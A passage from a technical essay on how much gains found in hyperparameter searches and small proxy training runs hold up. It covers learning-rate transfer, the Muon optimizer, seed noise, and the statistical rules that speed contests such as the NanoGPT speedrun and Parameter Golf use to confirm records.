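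Contests change this incentive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the baseline is the current record program, and anyone who finds better settings for it can claim the next record. Later contestants then have to beat the tuned version. AlgoPerf creates similar pressure, since each entry competes against others whose designers did their best to make them perform well.

AI agents could do the tedious work of tuning baselines, but they need to be told to, and their errors can favour either the new method or the baseline. In the Prime Intellect speedrun experiment, agents kept the old learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, which put the new optimizer at a disadvantage. The experiment's comparison of Claude and Codex was also uneven. Prime Intellect had originally planned to run only Claude, so Claude wrote almost all of the first set of files that organised the experiments. Codex later inherited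 those files, and nobody adapted them for it. Claude was far ahead by the end of that first search, but it is unknown how much of its lead came from working in a setup it had designed.

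## Do gains found in short, small training runs hold in large ones?

A well-tuned baseline and many seeds can show that a method is better at the size and training length the researcher tested. But many training cycles are fast because they are proxy runs, which use a smaller model, fewer steps or less data to predict how a configuration would do in the target run. The configuration that does best in a proxy run may not do best in the target run.

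### Why more trials don't help

The earlier calculation of how much of the best score is luck also works for proxies. Suppose the quality of configurations in the target run has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A score on the proxy equals this quality plus seed noise and a proxy error, which is how much better or worse the configuration suits the proxy than the target. Let both errors be independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points each. The best of 1,000 configurations then has these average leads over the mean:

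| Seeds per configuration | Lead on the proxy | Lead on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.62 | 1.04 |

Using more than ten seeds changes almost nothing, and about 0.6 points of the lead still don't carry over to the target run. More validation data of the same kind can't recover those points, because it only makes the measurement of the proxy more precise. With unlimited seeds, the shortfall grows to about 0.7 points when the number of trials is raised to 10,000, because the search has more chances to find something that suits only the proxy.

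### Learning curves that cross

A configuration that learns quickly at first can end up behind one that starts slowly. In a made-up example, configuration A has a loss of 3.0 + 1.2/√t after t minutes, and configuration B has a loss of 2.8 + 2/√t:

| Training time | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| 16 minutes | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 1 hour | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| 5 hours | 3.07 | 2.92 |

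A search with five-minute trials would choose A. A's lead of 0.16 is many times the usual variation between seeds, so repeating the runs would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

Real curves cross too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a version of Muon with Hyperball, an alternative to weight decay, starts slightly worse than ordinary Muon and overtakes it as the learning rate falls. (Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step.)

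*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains why short runs can favour learning rates that are too low. The paper models the loss as a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with noise in every gradient. A high learning rate makes the weights jitter in the steep directions, which raises the loss immediately. A low learning rate reduces the jitter but makes little progress along the flat directions.

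A case with two directions shows the size of the effect. Let the curvature h be 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and let the noise have a variance of 1. Training starts at the minimum of the steep direction and 10 units from the minimum of the flat one. With learning rate α, each step multiplies the average distance from the minimum by 1 − αh, and the variance of the jitter settles at αh/(2 − αh). The expected loss above the minimum is:

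| Training | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 steps, then 100 more at 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

After ten steps, the low learning rate is ahead. After 1,000 steps, the high rate leads slightly, and its advantage becomes clear once that rate is lowered and the jitter disappears. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with 1,000 directions. When they had an algorithm tune the learning rates of real neural networks by looking 100 steps ahead, it chose rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude. A proxy run is therefore a better guide if it includes the final phase, when the learning rate falls.

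### How often do small runs pick the right winner?

The best measurements come from studies of how to choose training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. It measured how often results from small models identified the better of two collections, meaning the one that gave the 1-billion-weight models a higher average score on ten question benchmarks. Results from models with about 150 million weights were right for roughly 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size took about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-weight model, partly because smaller models were trained on less text.

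An accuracy of 80% still means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 possible pairs. Some of these are probably close calls, since the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds on most tasks. Very small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but predicting it on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, took far more compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several sizes and extrapolating it, but none did better than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. Measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, improved predictions from very small models.

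In *DataDecide*, training settings depended on the size of the model but not on the training text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this makes the comparison misleading, because developers of a large model tune its settings to the data they have chosen. In one of their tests, a model did better at one learning rate when trained on a collection of web text than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At a slightly higher rate, the result reversed. Both rates were close to the best for that model.

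Wang and colleagues then ranked 23 data recipes with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models, up to 1 billion weights, tuned separately for each recipe. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, and on many individual types of text it was close to zero or negative. It rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower learning rates.

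Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η. The step changes the validation loss by roughly −ηa + η²b/2, where a measures how well the training text pushes the weights in the direction that helps on the validation text, and b depends on the curvature of the loss. At a very low η, only a matters, and the ranking of datasets by a changes little with model size. At ordinary learning rates, b can reverse that ranking. Training at a very low learning rate therefore works for comparing datasets, but it can't help a researcher choose the learning rate itself.

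### Moving the learning rate to a larger model

The best learning rate usually changes with the width of a network, the number of units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates this with a network of width n whose output is the sum of n products v_i·u_i, times the input. Each u_i is around 1. A training step adds the same multiple of u_i to each v_i, so all n products move in the same direction and the output changes in proportion to n. A learning rate that suits a width of 256 can therefore be far too high for a width of 8,192. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten between these widths.

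The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, corrects for this by scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate with the width. The best base learning rate then stays roughly the same, so a researcher can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* reports doing this for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Tuning a model with 40 million weights took 7% as much compute as the full training run, and the large model beat the published results. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves for a simple linear network that the best rate approaches a fixed value as the width grows, while under the standard set-up it shifts towards zero.

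In long runs of modern language models, muP alone is less reliable. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. For the rest of the run, the size of each update relative to the weights is what matters. With the optimizer AdamW, this ratio settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. When a network becomes m times as wide, muP divides η by m. If λ stays the same, the updates become too small later in training and the best learning rate shifts, which a transfer test that stops early can miss. Multiplying λ by m as well keeps ηλ constant, and the best rate then carries over well.

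The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), muP carried the best peak learning rate from narrow to wide models, but going from 5,000 to 20,000 steps lowered the best rate. Wu and colleagues found the opposite bias, probably because their short runs ended before the learning rate came down. So a short run can suggest a rate that is too low or too high, depending on its schedule.

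#### Fitting the trend instead

Researchers can also find the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a formula to the results. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models to do this, using nearly a million GPU-hours. For a model with N weights and D tokens of text, they found a best learning rate of 1.79·N^−0.713·D^0.307 and a best batch size of 0.58·D^0.571 tokens. They left the largest setting, 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, out of the fit and used it as a test. The formulas' settings gave a loss within 0.1% of the best of 120 models trained there. An older formula from OpenAI gave a loss almost 1% above the best, or about 0.02 at a loss of 2.3, which is as large as many gains reported for new methods.

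*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers trained one model with 4 billion weights at their fitted rate, which is proportional to N^−0.222·D^−0.351, and another with settings that muP transferred from a model with 2 billion. The fitted rate gave 43.5% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, compared with 42.2% for muP, and it also did better at 12 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer models need muP less because they contain a normalisation step that keeps their internal values stable. When they ignored this step in their measurements, the instability that muP should prevent came back.

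The two formulas seem to contradict each other about data. They multiply the proxy's best learning rate by these factors:

| Change from proxy to target | Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the weights | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 10 times the data | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| 10 times both | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Batch size explains part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues kept it fixed, while Li and colleagues let it grow with the data, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, and shows that some rules for enlarging the batch make the best rate rise with the amount of data. Under the square-root rule, the batch growth in Li and colleagues' formula would raise the 0.45 in the table to about 0.86. The learning-rate schedules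 also differed, which may explain the rest of the gap.

When model and data grow together, as they usually do, both formulas give a lower learning rate. A researcher who copied the proxy's best rate to a model ten times as large, with ten times the data, would train it at 2.5 to 4 times the larger model's best rate. A good method could then look bad at the larger scale only because the learning rate was too high.

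### Muon, a success from small runs

Muon is the best-known case of a gain that held at a much larger scale. For each layer's weight matrix, it averages recent gradients into an update matrix and then makes this matrix approximately orthogonal, so that the step is about equally large in every direction. The exact calculation would be too slow, but Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested a faster method, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In quick CIFAR-10 runs, Jordan and his collaborators found that a rough result was good enough. Five rounds of the iteration bring the step sizes to between 0.68 and 1.13 instead of exactly 1.

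In October 2024 Muon cut the NanoGPT record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It needed about a third less text than Adam and added less than 2% to the running time. Muon was later used to train the much larger GLM-4.5 and, in a modified version called MuonClip, Kimi K2. This shows that it works at that scale, but measuring its gain there would take a second full-size run with a well-tuned AdamW.

The comparisons that exist support a real but smaller gain:

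- **Language models, 1.2 billion weights:** *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* finds that plain Muon saves about as much text as Wen and colleagues had measured, roughly 10% compared with AdamW. The Hyperball version saves 20 to 30%, and more in longer runs.
- **Image generators, 1.3 to 15 billion weights:** *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a lower loss per step at all four sizes, and image-quality scores 13 to 19% better than AdamW's. But AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner in actual time, because each of its steps is faster.

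The whole speedrun recipe of October 2024 also worked at a larger scale, cutting the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 2.5. The recipe had trained the small contest model about 3.5 times as fast as the original program, so some of the gain may have been lost at the larger size. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the small model had to reach a target loss and the large one a score on HellaSwag.

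### Gains that shrink or grow

The speedups that Wen and colleagues measured shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, a small speedup remained but no longer improved the benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW. The formula they fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but this extrapolates from small runs. In the follow-up paper, the Hyperball version of Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's at 8 billion weights. That comparison used a different version of Muon and settings chosen by hand, so it doesn't refute the prediction for plain Muon.

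The best optimizer also changed with the amount of training text. Muon led when the models trained on one to four times the usual amount for their size, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at eight times. Batch size can also change the ranking. A 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two relatives of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the benchmark's most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while their own runs used at least 0.4 million. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) fits this explanation because it finds that AdamW becomes unstable as batches grow, while Muon continues to outperform it. A proxy run on one or two GPUs, where small batches are convenient, could therefore hide much of Muon's advantage.

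A small run can understate a gain even when the comparison is fair. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a rule for scaling weight decay with Muon. At small scale, about 90% of the reported gain vanished once the baseline's weight decay was equally well tuned. The remaining gain grew from 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active weights rose eightfold.

Hans Gundlach, who studied the speedrun's records, compared the main contest with a parallel one for a model about three times as large. The gains were very similar but slightly larger in the small model. Most of the progress in the larger contest came from adopting the small model's improvements all at once, which is good evidence that they transfer across a threefold difference in size. Gundlach warns that some improvements, such as special adjustments to the learning rate, work only at one scale. Jordan agrees that some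 speedrun methods probably won't scale, and gives the example of the limit on the model's output scores, which contestants had tuned to set a record in January 2025.

The changes that matter most for large models may be hard to find in short, small training runs. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. A search on small models can reject such a change because its benefit is still too small to see, and keep a trick that helps only small models.

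### Tests for a gain that exists only on the proxy

The most direct test is to repeat the comparison at two or three sizes and see whether the gain changes. Suppose two methods lower the loss of language models by these amounts:

| Model size | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million weights | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 300 million | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 900 million | 0.016 | 0.021 |

A search at the smallest size would pick X, but X's gain shrinks by 0.012 each time the model triples in size and would almost vanish at 2.7 billion weights. Y is the better choice for a large model, but a researcher would need to test more than one size to see X's gain shrink.

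The researcher needs enough seeds to tell a trend from noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.008, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.011, which is as large as the change from one row to the next. With eight seeds for each method and baseline, the standard error of each gain falls to 0.004, and X's total decline of 0.024 is about four times its own standard error. Most of these seeds take relatively little compute at the smaller sizes. If the amount of text grows with the model, tripling the model's size multiplies the compute for a run by nine, so eight seeds at 100 million weights take less compute than one run at 300 million.

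To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should also retune at least the learning rate for both the new method and the baseline at every size. *Tune the Baseline First* recommends this for all optimizer comparisons. Each run should complete its learning-rate schedule, and at least one size should have a second, longer run to check whether the training curves cross. For methods that make each step slower, the researcher should record training time as well as steps.

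Researchers can then test the trend at the largest size they can train. They fit the gain at the smaller sizes, write down the gain they expect at the largest, and only then train there. Wen and colleagues checked their formula for AdamW's hyperparameters this way, running a full search at 1.2 billion weights. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found. A trend that fails such a check is a poor basis for decisions about a model many times larger.

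## How can a gain found by a large search be confirmed?

Even a gain that holds at several model sizes was first picked as the best result of a search, and such results usually look better than they are. Faster training can also help with this problem, because a researcher who can do 1,000 runs doesn't have to use all of them to try new configurations.

### Repeated runs or more configurations

In the normal model used earlier to separate luck from quality, let the true quality of configurations and the run-to-run noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The researcher has 1,000 runs and trains k configurations r times each, averaging the scores of each one. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by r. The winner's true quality is then m(k)/√(1 + 1/r) above the mean, and its score is too high by 1/r of that amount:

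| Configurations | Runs of each | Winner's true quality | Inflation of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.19 | 0.11 |

When runs are noisy enough, trying 100 configurations ten times each gives a slightly better winner than trying 1,000 once, and the researcher knows its quality far more precisely. With less noise, the repeated runs give a slightly worse winner. In the earlier example, with a spread of 0.4 points and noise of 0.3, the winner of 1,000 single runs has a true quality 1.04 points above average, compared with 0.98 for 100 configurations run ten times. However, the repeated runs overstate the winner's quality by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.58 for the single runs.

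The table assumes that the noise is independent between runs of the same configuration. This is reasonable for noise from the seed, but a validation set that happens to suit one configuration will raise its score in every run. If half of the noise variance came from such a fixed effect, averaging ten runs would reduce the variance only from 1 to 0.55. The winner of 100 configurations would then have a true quality of 2.01 and an inflation of 1.11, so trying 1,000 configurations once each would find a better one. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for language models, where the seed causes nearly all of the noise, than for tasks with a few hundred validation examples.

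### Search widely, then rerun the finalists

Most configurations in a search are clearly not the best after one run, so repeating all of them wastes compute. A researcher can get more from the same 1,000 runs in stages:

1. Train 800 configurations once.
2. Retrain the best 20 nine times each with new seeds, and rank them by the new scores alone.
3. Retrain the winner 20 times with further seeds, score it on data that no earlier stage used, and report that average.

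In the normal model, the winner's true quality is about 2.9, well above anything in the table. The runs in the last stage are confirmation runs, which check a configuration the researcher has already chosen, so their average has no selection bias. Its standard error is 1/√20, or 0.22. The nine runs per finalist can't confirm the result, because the researcher used them to pick the winner and the winner's average over them is still about 0.25 too high.

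*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows how much scores and rankings can change when finalists are rerun with new seeds. The study used random search and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws new candidates near the best earlier ones, to find extra reward signals to guide a reinforcement-learning program. Each candidate ran on three seeds per task during the search, and three finalists from each method then ran on ten new ones. In the search, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate scored 0.610. In the rerun, a different CMA-ES candidate came out best, scoring 0.596, and the random-search winner scored 0.632.

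All three CMA-ES finalists lost between 0.096 and 0.179 points, as expected if luck had helped select them. But all three random-search finalists gained, which selection bias can't explain. The new seeds may have been easier or harder for particular candidates, so the study is better evidence for rerunning finalists than for a precise estimate of the bias.

Loops that build on their own best result need reruns during the search too. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a loop that improves the instructions and tools around a language model. Three versions that the loop accepted scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at first, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. In another series, one lucky score was so high that the loop rejected the next eight candidates, although all of them were within the noise of the version they had to beat.

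The remedy was to remeasure every accepted version before judging the next candidate. This takes little extra compute because loops reject most candidates. In Karpathy's run of about 700 changes, the agent kept about 20, so eight reruns of each would have added about 160 runs, or 23%.

Researchers also need to stop changing the method before they confirm it. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) studies ways to choose hyperparameters for image classifiers that will be used on a different kind of image from those they were trained on. After an exploratory stage, the researchers froze one rule and tested it on two new datasets. It gave no reliable gain, though they couldn't exclude a small one. The rule chose a different configuration from ordinary validation in 12 tasks, and in 10 of them its choice did better than ordinary validation's with some of the five seeds and worse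 with others. The same happened in 11 of 14 tasks for a variant of the rule. With only one run per task, the result would have depended largely on the seed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Before confirming a gain, a researcher can calculate how many runs the comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds, d the smallest true difference worth detecting, and n the number of runs of each method. Then

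n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / d².

The value z_α sets the risk of accepting a worthless method and is 2.33 for a risk of 1%. The value z_β sets the chance of detecting a real difference of size d and is 1.28 for a chance of 90%. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the baseline's average is noisy too.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides realistic numbers. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a post about the record of 81.2 seconds, gives a standard deviation of about 0.0014 in the validation loss:

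| True difference in loss | Runs of each program | GPU-hours for both, at 81.2 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0028 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.0014 | 27 | 9.7 |
| 0.0007 | 105 | 38 |
| 0.00035 | 417 | 150 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. When that number is very small, one or two more runs are needed because the researcher must estimate σ from the same runs.

The number of runs needed to confirm a gain depends on how likely the test should be to detect it. Jordan estimates that 133 fast CIFAR-10 runs are enough to detect a gain of 0.02 points, but that many runs give only a 50% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, because the measured gain falls below its true value half the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes 420 runs, which is still only 23 minutes of training at 3.29 seconds per run.

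*The FID Lottery* (2026), which trained image generators of several sizes with many seeds, shows how luck can look like a real gain without such a calculation. At the largest size, the luckiest seed needed 1 million steps to reach the quality that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. A paper with one run per method could report this as a twofold speedup. The study gives the smallest detectable gap as 2σ/√N for N seeds, or 0.9σ for five seeds. This is too optimistic for comparing two methods because it leaves out the noise in the baseline and the risk of missing a real gain. By the formula above, five runs of each method reliably detect only a gap of about 2.3σ or more.

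### What the speed contests require

Organizers of speed contests have had to turn these ideas into explicit rules. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Jordan requires enough runs to show, with p below 0.01, that the program's mean validation loss is at most 3.28. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program's true mean loss were exactly 3.28.

The record of 81.2 seconds illustrates the test. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports ten runs with a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error is 0.00105/√10 = 0.00033, so the mean is 0.00135, or 4.1 standard errors, below the target, which gives p ≈ 0.0014 for ten runs. The post puts this p-value next to a comparison with the old record program, whose mean loss was 3.27941, but the posted figures give p ≈ 0.1 for that comparison.

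Under the rule, a new record has to reach the target loss in less time, but its loss doesn't have to be lower than the old record's. The evidence that the new component works comes from comparing the two programs with the schedule shortened to 1,410 steps. The old program's mean loss was 3.28316, too high to qualify, while the program with the new component reached 3.27865, a difference of about ten standard errors.

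Ten new runs of the old program with its normal schedule had a standard deviation of 0.00145, which gives p ≈ 0.12 against the target, so the old program would have failed the rule on these runs. The difference in hardware may have contributed, since the post used H200 GPUs instead of the contest's H100s. But a program that qualifies by a thin margin is also likely to have had some luck in its qualifying runs.

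#### The optimizer track

The speedrun's step-counting track replaces the p-value with a fixed margin. According to Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization*, a recipe passes if (3.28 − mean loss) × √n is at least 0.004, where n is the number of runs. With a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. The more runs an entrant provides, the closer the mean may be to the target:

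| Runs | Highest mean loss that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2760 |
| 4 | 3.2780 |
| 8 | 3.2786 |
| 31 | 3.2793 |

A group of AI agents working on this track set itself a slightly stricter limit, and its *Leaderboard* requires a single run to score below 3.275.

A fixed margin is easy to check and doesn't depend on estimating the noise from a handful of runs. But some recipes are noisier than others, and the same margin is weaker evidence for those. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, a schedule that changed the length of the training texts raised the standard deviation to 0.0023. At that level, the margin of 0.004 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04.

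Neither rule fixes the number of runs in advance. An entrant can keep adding runs until the average passes, so a recipe that falls just short of the target has several chances to pass by luck. In the agents' search described by Prime Intellect, Claude's recipe at 2,950 steps passed with 31 seeds and a margin of 0.00439, while a Codex recipe at 2,949 steps had a margin of 0.00446 after eight seeds. The later comparison of 18 models prevented this by fixing the number of runs at eight.

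Hu and colleagues also repeated one of their own results. With eight seeds, their change to Muon's momentum cut a record recipe from 2,690 steps to 2,635. A second set of runs on another GPU gave 2,645, which is still an improvement, but of 45 steps instead of 55.

#### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran for eight weeks in 2026. Entrants trained a language model for at most ten minutes on eight H100s, and the weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The rules, hosted on Mintlify, required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) and to include enough runs to show that improvement at p < 0.01. Entrants could tune hyperparameters over many runs, but OpenAI could disqualify anyone who searched for lucky seeds. Changes that only made the code faster needed no statistical evidence.

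The required gain was far larger than needed to account for noise. One record entry, *SP8192 + GPTQ Embeddings + Depth Recurrence + MuonEq-R + SDClip* (2026), averaged 1.08563 bits per byte over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. If the rule is stated in nats per byte, the required gain is 0.0072 bits per byte, about ten times that standard deviation.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, and that most of them mentioned using AI agents. When an entry that broke the rules got a very good score, other agents sometimes copied its idea, so one error could spread through many submissions. OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. This protects against invented or mistaken scores, but a rerun with the entrant's own seeds would also reproduce a lucky result.

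#### Picking the fastest run

Training time varies from run to run, so an entrant in a speed contest can gain by submitting only the fastest run. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* examined this possibility. The organizers trained the top single-machine entries several times and found fairly little variation in the time. The entries almost always reached the required accuracy, although a few CIFAR-10 entries whose learning rate repeatedly rose and fell were less reliable. Since entrants were cutting times by large factors, choosing the best run could not have helped them much. It matters more when records differ by 1%, because if running times vary by 3%, the fastest of ten attempts is about 4.6% faster than the average one.

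A 2026 speedrun for LoRA fine-tuning, a way of adapting a trained language model that takes little compute, was designed to prevent this. Its organizer, the Hugging Face user vineeth98, reruns every claimed record three times with new seeds on the same hardware, ranks it by the average time, and allows only one verification per version of the code.

Even so, a dispute arose over a baseline whose three runs took about 525, 525 and 953 seconds. The slow run had waited for files to load, so the organizer decided to drop and replace such outliers. A commenter objected that removing only slow runs makes times look too good. The organizer agreed, withdrew the rule and now loads the files before the clock starts. The commenter also estimated that, with a 5% spread, two three-run averages must differ by about 4% to be ranked.

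### Why a significant result can still be luck

A threshold of p < 0.01 limits the risk of a false positive for one candidate. If an agent tests 1,000 worthless candidates, about ten will pass by chance, each with convincing-looking runs. Submitting those runs to a contest does little to show that the gain is real, because the agent used them to choose the candidate.

Retesting the candidates that pass, using new seeds, removes most of the false discoveries. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidates are truly better, and the test detects a real gain 90% of the time. Then 18 good candidates and about 10 worthless ones pass, so over a third of the apparent discoveries are false. When these 28 are retested, about 16 good candidates pass and, on average, 0.1 worthless ones. The second round takes less than 3% as many runs as the first.

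The contest rules don't require entrants to report how many candidates they tried. The class project behind *modded nanoGPT WR* worked on a couple of dozen ideas. If 24 worthless ideas were each tested at the 1% level, there would be a 21% chance that at least one passed. The strongest protection is to require entrants to freeze their code before someone else runs it with new seeds, as the LoRA speedrun does.

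A record also can't show which of its changes helped. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a record about eight times as fast as its starting program but warns that the successive records aren't controlled comparisons. It credits individual changes using a separate experiment that runs every version with matching settings and several seeds.

#### Corrections for many comparisons

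Researchers can also adjust the significance test for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-positive risk by the number of tests, so with 1,000 candidates and an overall risk of 1%, each candidate needs p < 0.00001. This raises z_α in the sample-size formula from 2.33 to 4.26, which requires about 2.4 times as many runs per candidate. To detect a difference of one standard deviation, a researcher needs 62 runs of each method instead of 27. Testing all 1,000 candidates this way takes far more runs than rerunning the 28 that passed.

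The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries, for example to 10%. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position i where the p-value is at most i × 0.10/1,000, and accepts all candidates up to that position as discoveries. If the 20th p-value is 0.002 or lower, the researcher can accept at least 20 candidates and expect no more than about a tenth of those accepted to be false. This suits a search that passes a shortlist to a second stage, but not a paper that announces a single winner.

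Both corrections require counting every candidate, including the abandoned ones. *Regimes* (2026), which describes a loop that improves a system for answering questions from long chat histories, notes that its single p-value understates the problem if many candidates were scored on the confirmation set. The loop's gains on its tuning data varied widely between runs, up to 0.18, while its gains on held-out data stayed small and positive. The five data splits came from the same 500 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests would be.

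Corrections also become unreliable when the candidates depend on earlier results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out that the stated false-positive rate of a significance test holds for one candidate on new examples. The rate is no longer guaranteed if the best of several candidates is tested on the examples used to pick it, or if the same examples are reused round after round.

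The paper's remedy for reporting is to score the first and last versions on 64 examples that the loop never used. This removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. If the two versions differ on a fifth of the examples, the standard error is roughly √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,000 unused examples.

### When there is little data

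Rerunning with new seeds is enough to confirm a gain when most of the noise comes from the seed. On small datasets, much of the noise comes from the validation examples, and researchers can't always set aside a large untouched test set.

In nested cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. The researcher tunes the model from scratch on the other four, usually with an inner cross-validation, and scores the chosen model on the part set aside. The researcher repeats this for each part and averages the scores, so each score in the average comes from data that had no influence on tuning the model being scored.

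With 200 configurations and five folds at both levels, nested cross-validation takes 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 training runs, plus a few to retrain the winning configurations. Tuning alone takes 1,000. Since the five outer rounds may choose different settings, the result describes the tuning procedure and not one particular model.

The best evidence that nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation comes from Cawley and Talbot, who found that tuning once on all the data before cross-validating made the error look lower on all 13 datasets they tested. But nested cross-validation corrects only for selection done inside its loop, so a researcher who runs it for 50 ideas and reports the best result introduces selection bias again.

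Ordinary cross-validation can improve the choice of configuration. Schneider and colleagues analysed tuning records and measured how far the chosen configuration's test score fell short of the best one in the search. Compared with a single validation split, five-fold cross-validation reduced this shortfall by an average of 0.0058, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Repeating it five times increased the average reduction to 0.0074 but took 25 training runs per configuration instead of five, so most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

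Setting aside extra data only to choose the winner can make the final model worse, because it leaves less data for tuning. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque that found this when tuning a standard classifier on 118 datasets. In AIRA2, a separate set for the final choice helped only slightly.

#### New splits for every configuration

Researchers can also draw a new random split of the data for each configuration, which takes no extra training runs. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found that this greatly improves the results of tuning with a single validation split, and can often make them as good as those from standard cross-validation.

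The evidence favours drawing new splits mainly when each configuration is validated on a single split, since new splits did not reduce overtuning overall in the records of Schneider and colleagues. With a single split and ROC AUC as the metric, they reduced the shortfall of the chosen configuration by 0.0057, about as much as five-fold cross-validation did on average. But new splits also inflate the winning validation score, so a researcher who uses them should never report that score as the model's accuracy.

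#### Feedback of one bit

To protect the validation set from an agent, a researcher can tell the agent only whether each trial beat the best so far. Bertran and colleagues tested this one-bit feedback, and their agents did about as well with it as with full scores.

This method requires no extra training runs, but the agent can no longer tell a near miss from a complete failure. It also doesn't protect against lucky seeds, so if a trial wins by luck, the agent is wrongly told that its change helped. The program that gives the answers should therefore retrain each new leader with new seeds, keep the new average hidden from the agent, and compare later trials with that average.

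### Do strict rules reject real gains?

Much progress comes from small improvements, which strict rules can reject. For example, the 31 NanoGPT improvements of less than 1% in Brunborg's list can together shorten training by up to 27%. Parameter Golf's rules would have rejected small improvements in its loss, however well the entrant had tested them.

There is evidence that stricter rules for accepting changes don't help a search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* compared a simple rule, keeping any change that scored better, with more careful ones, including one that chose a candidate on half of the examples and kept it only if it also won on the other half. In a study planned in advance, none of the careful rules gave better final results over whole runs than the simple rule. Drawing new examples in every round didn't raise the final gain either, although the researchers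 tried this in only one setting.

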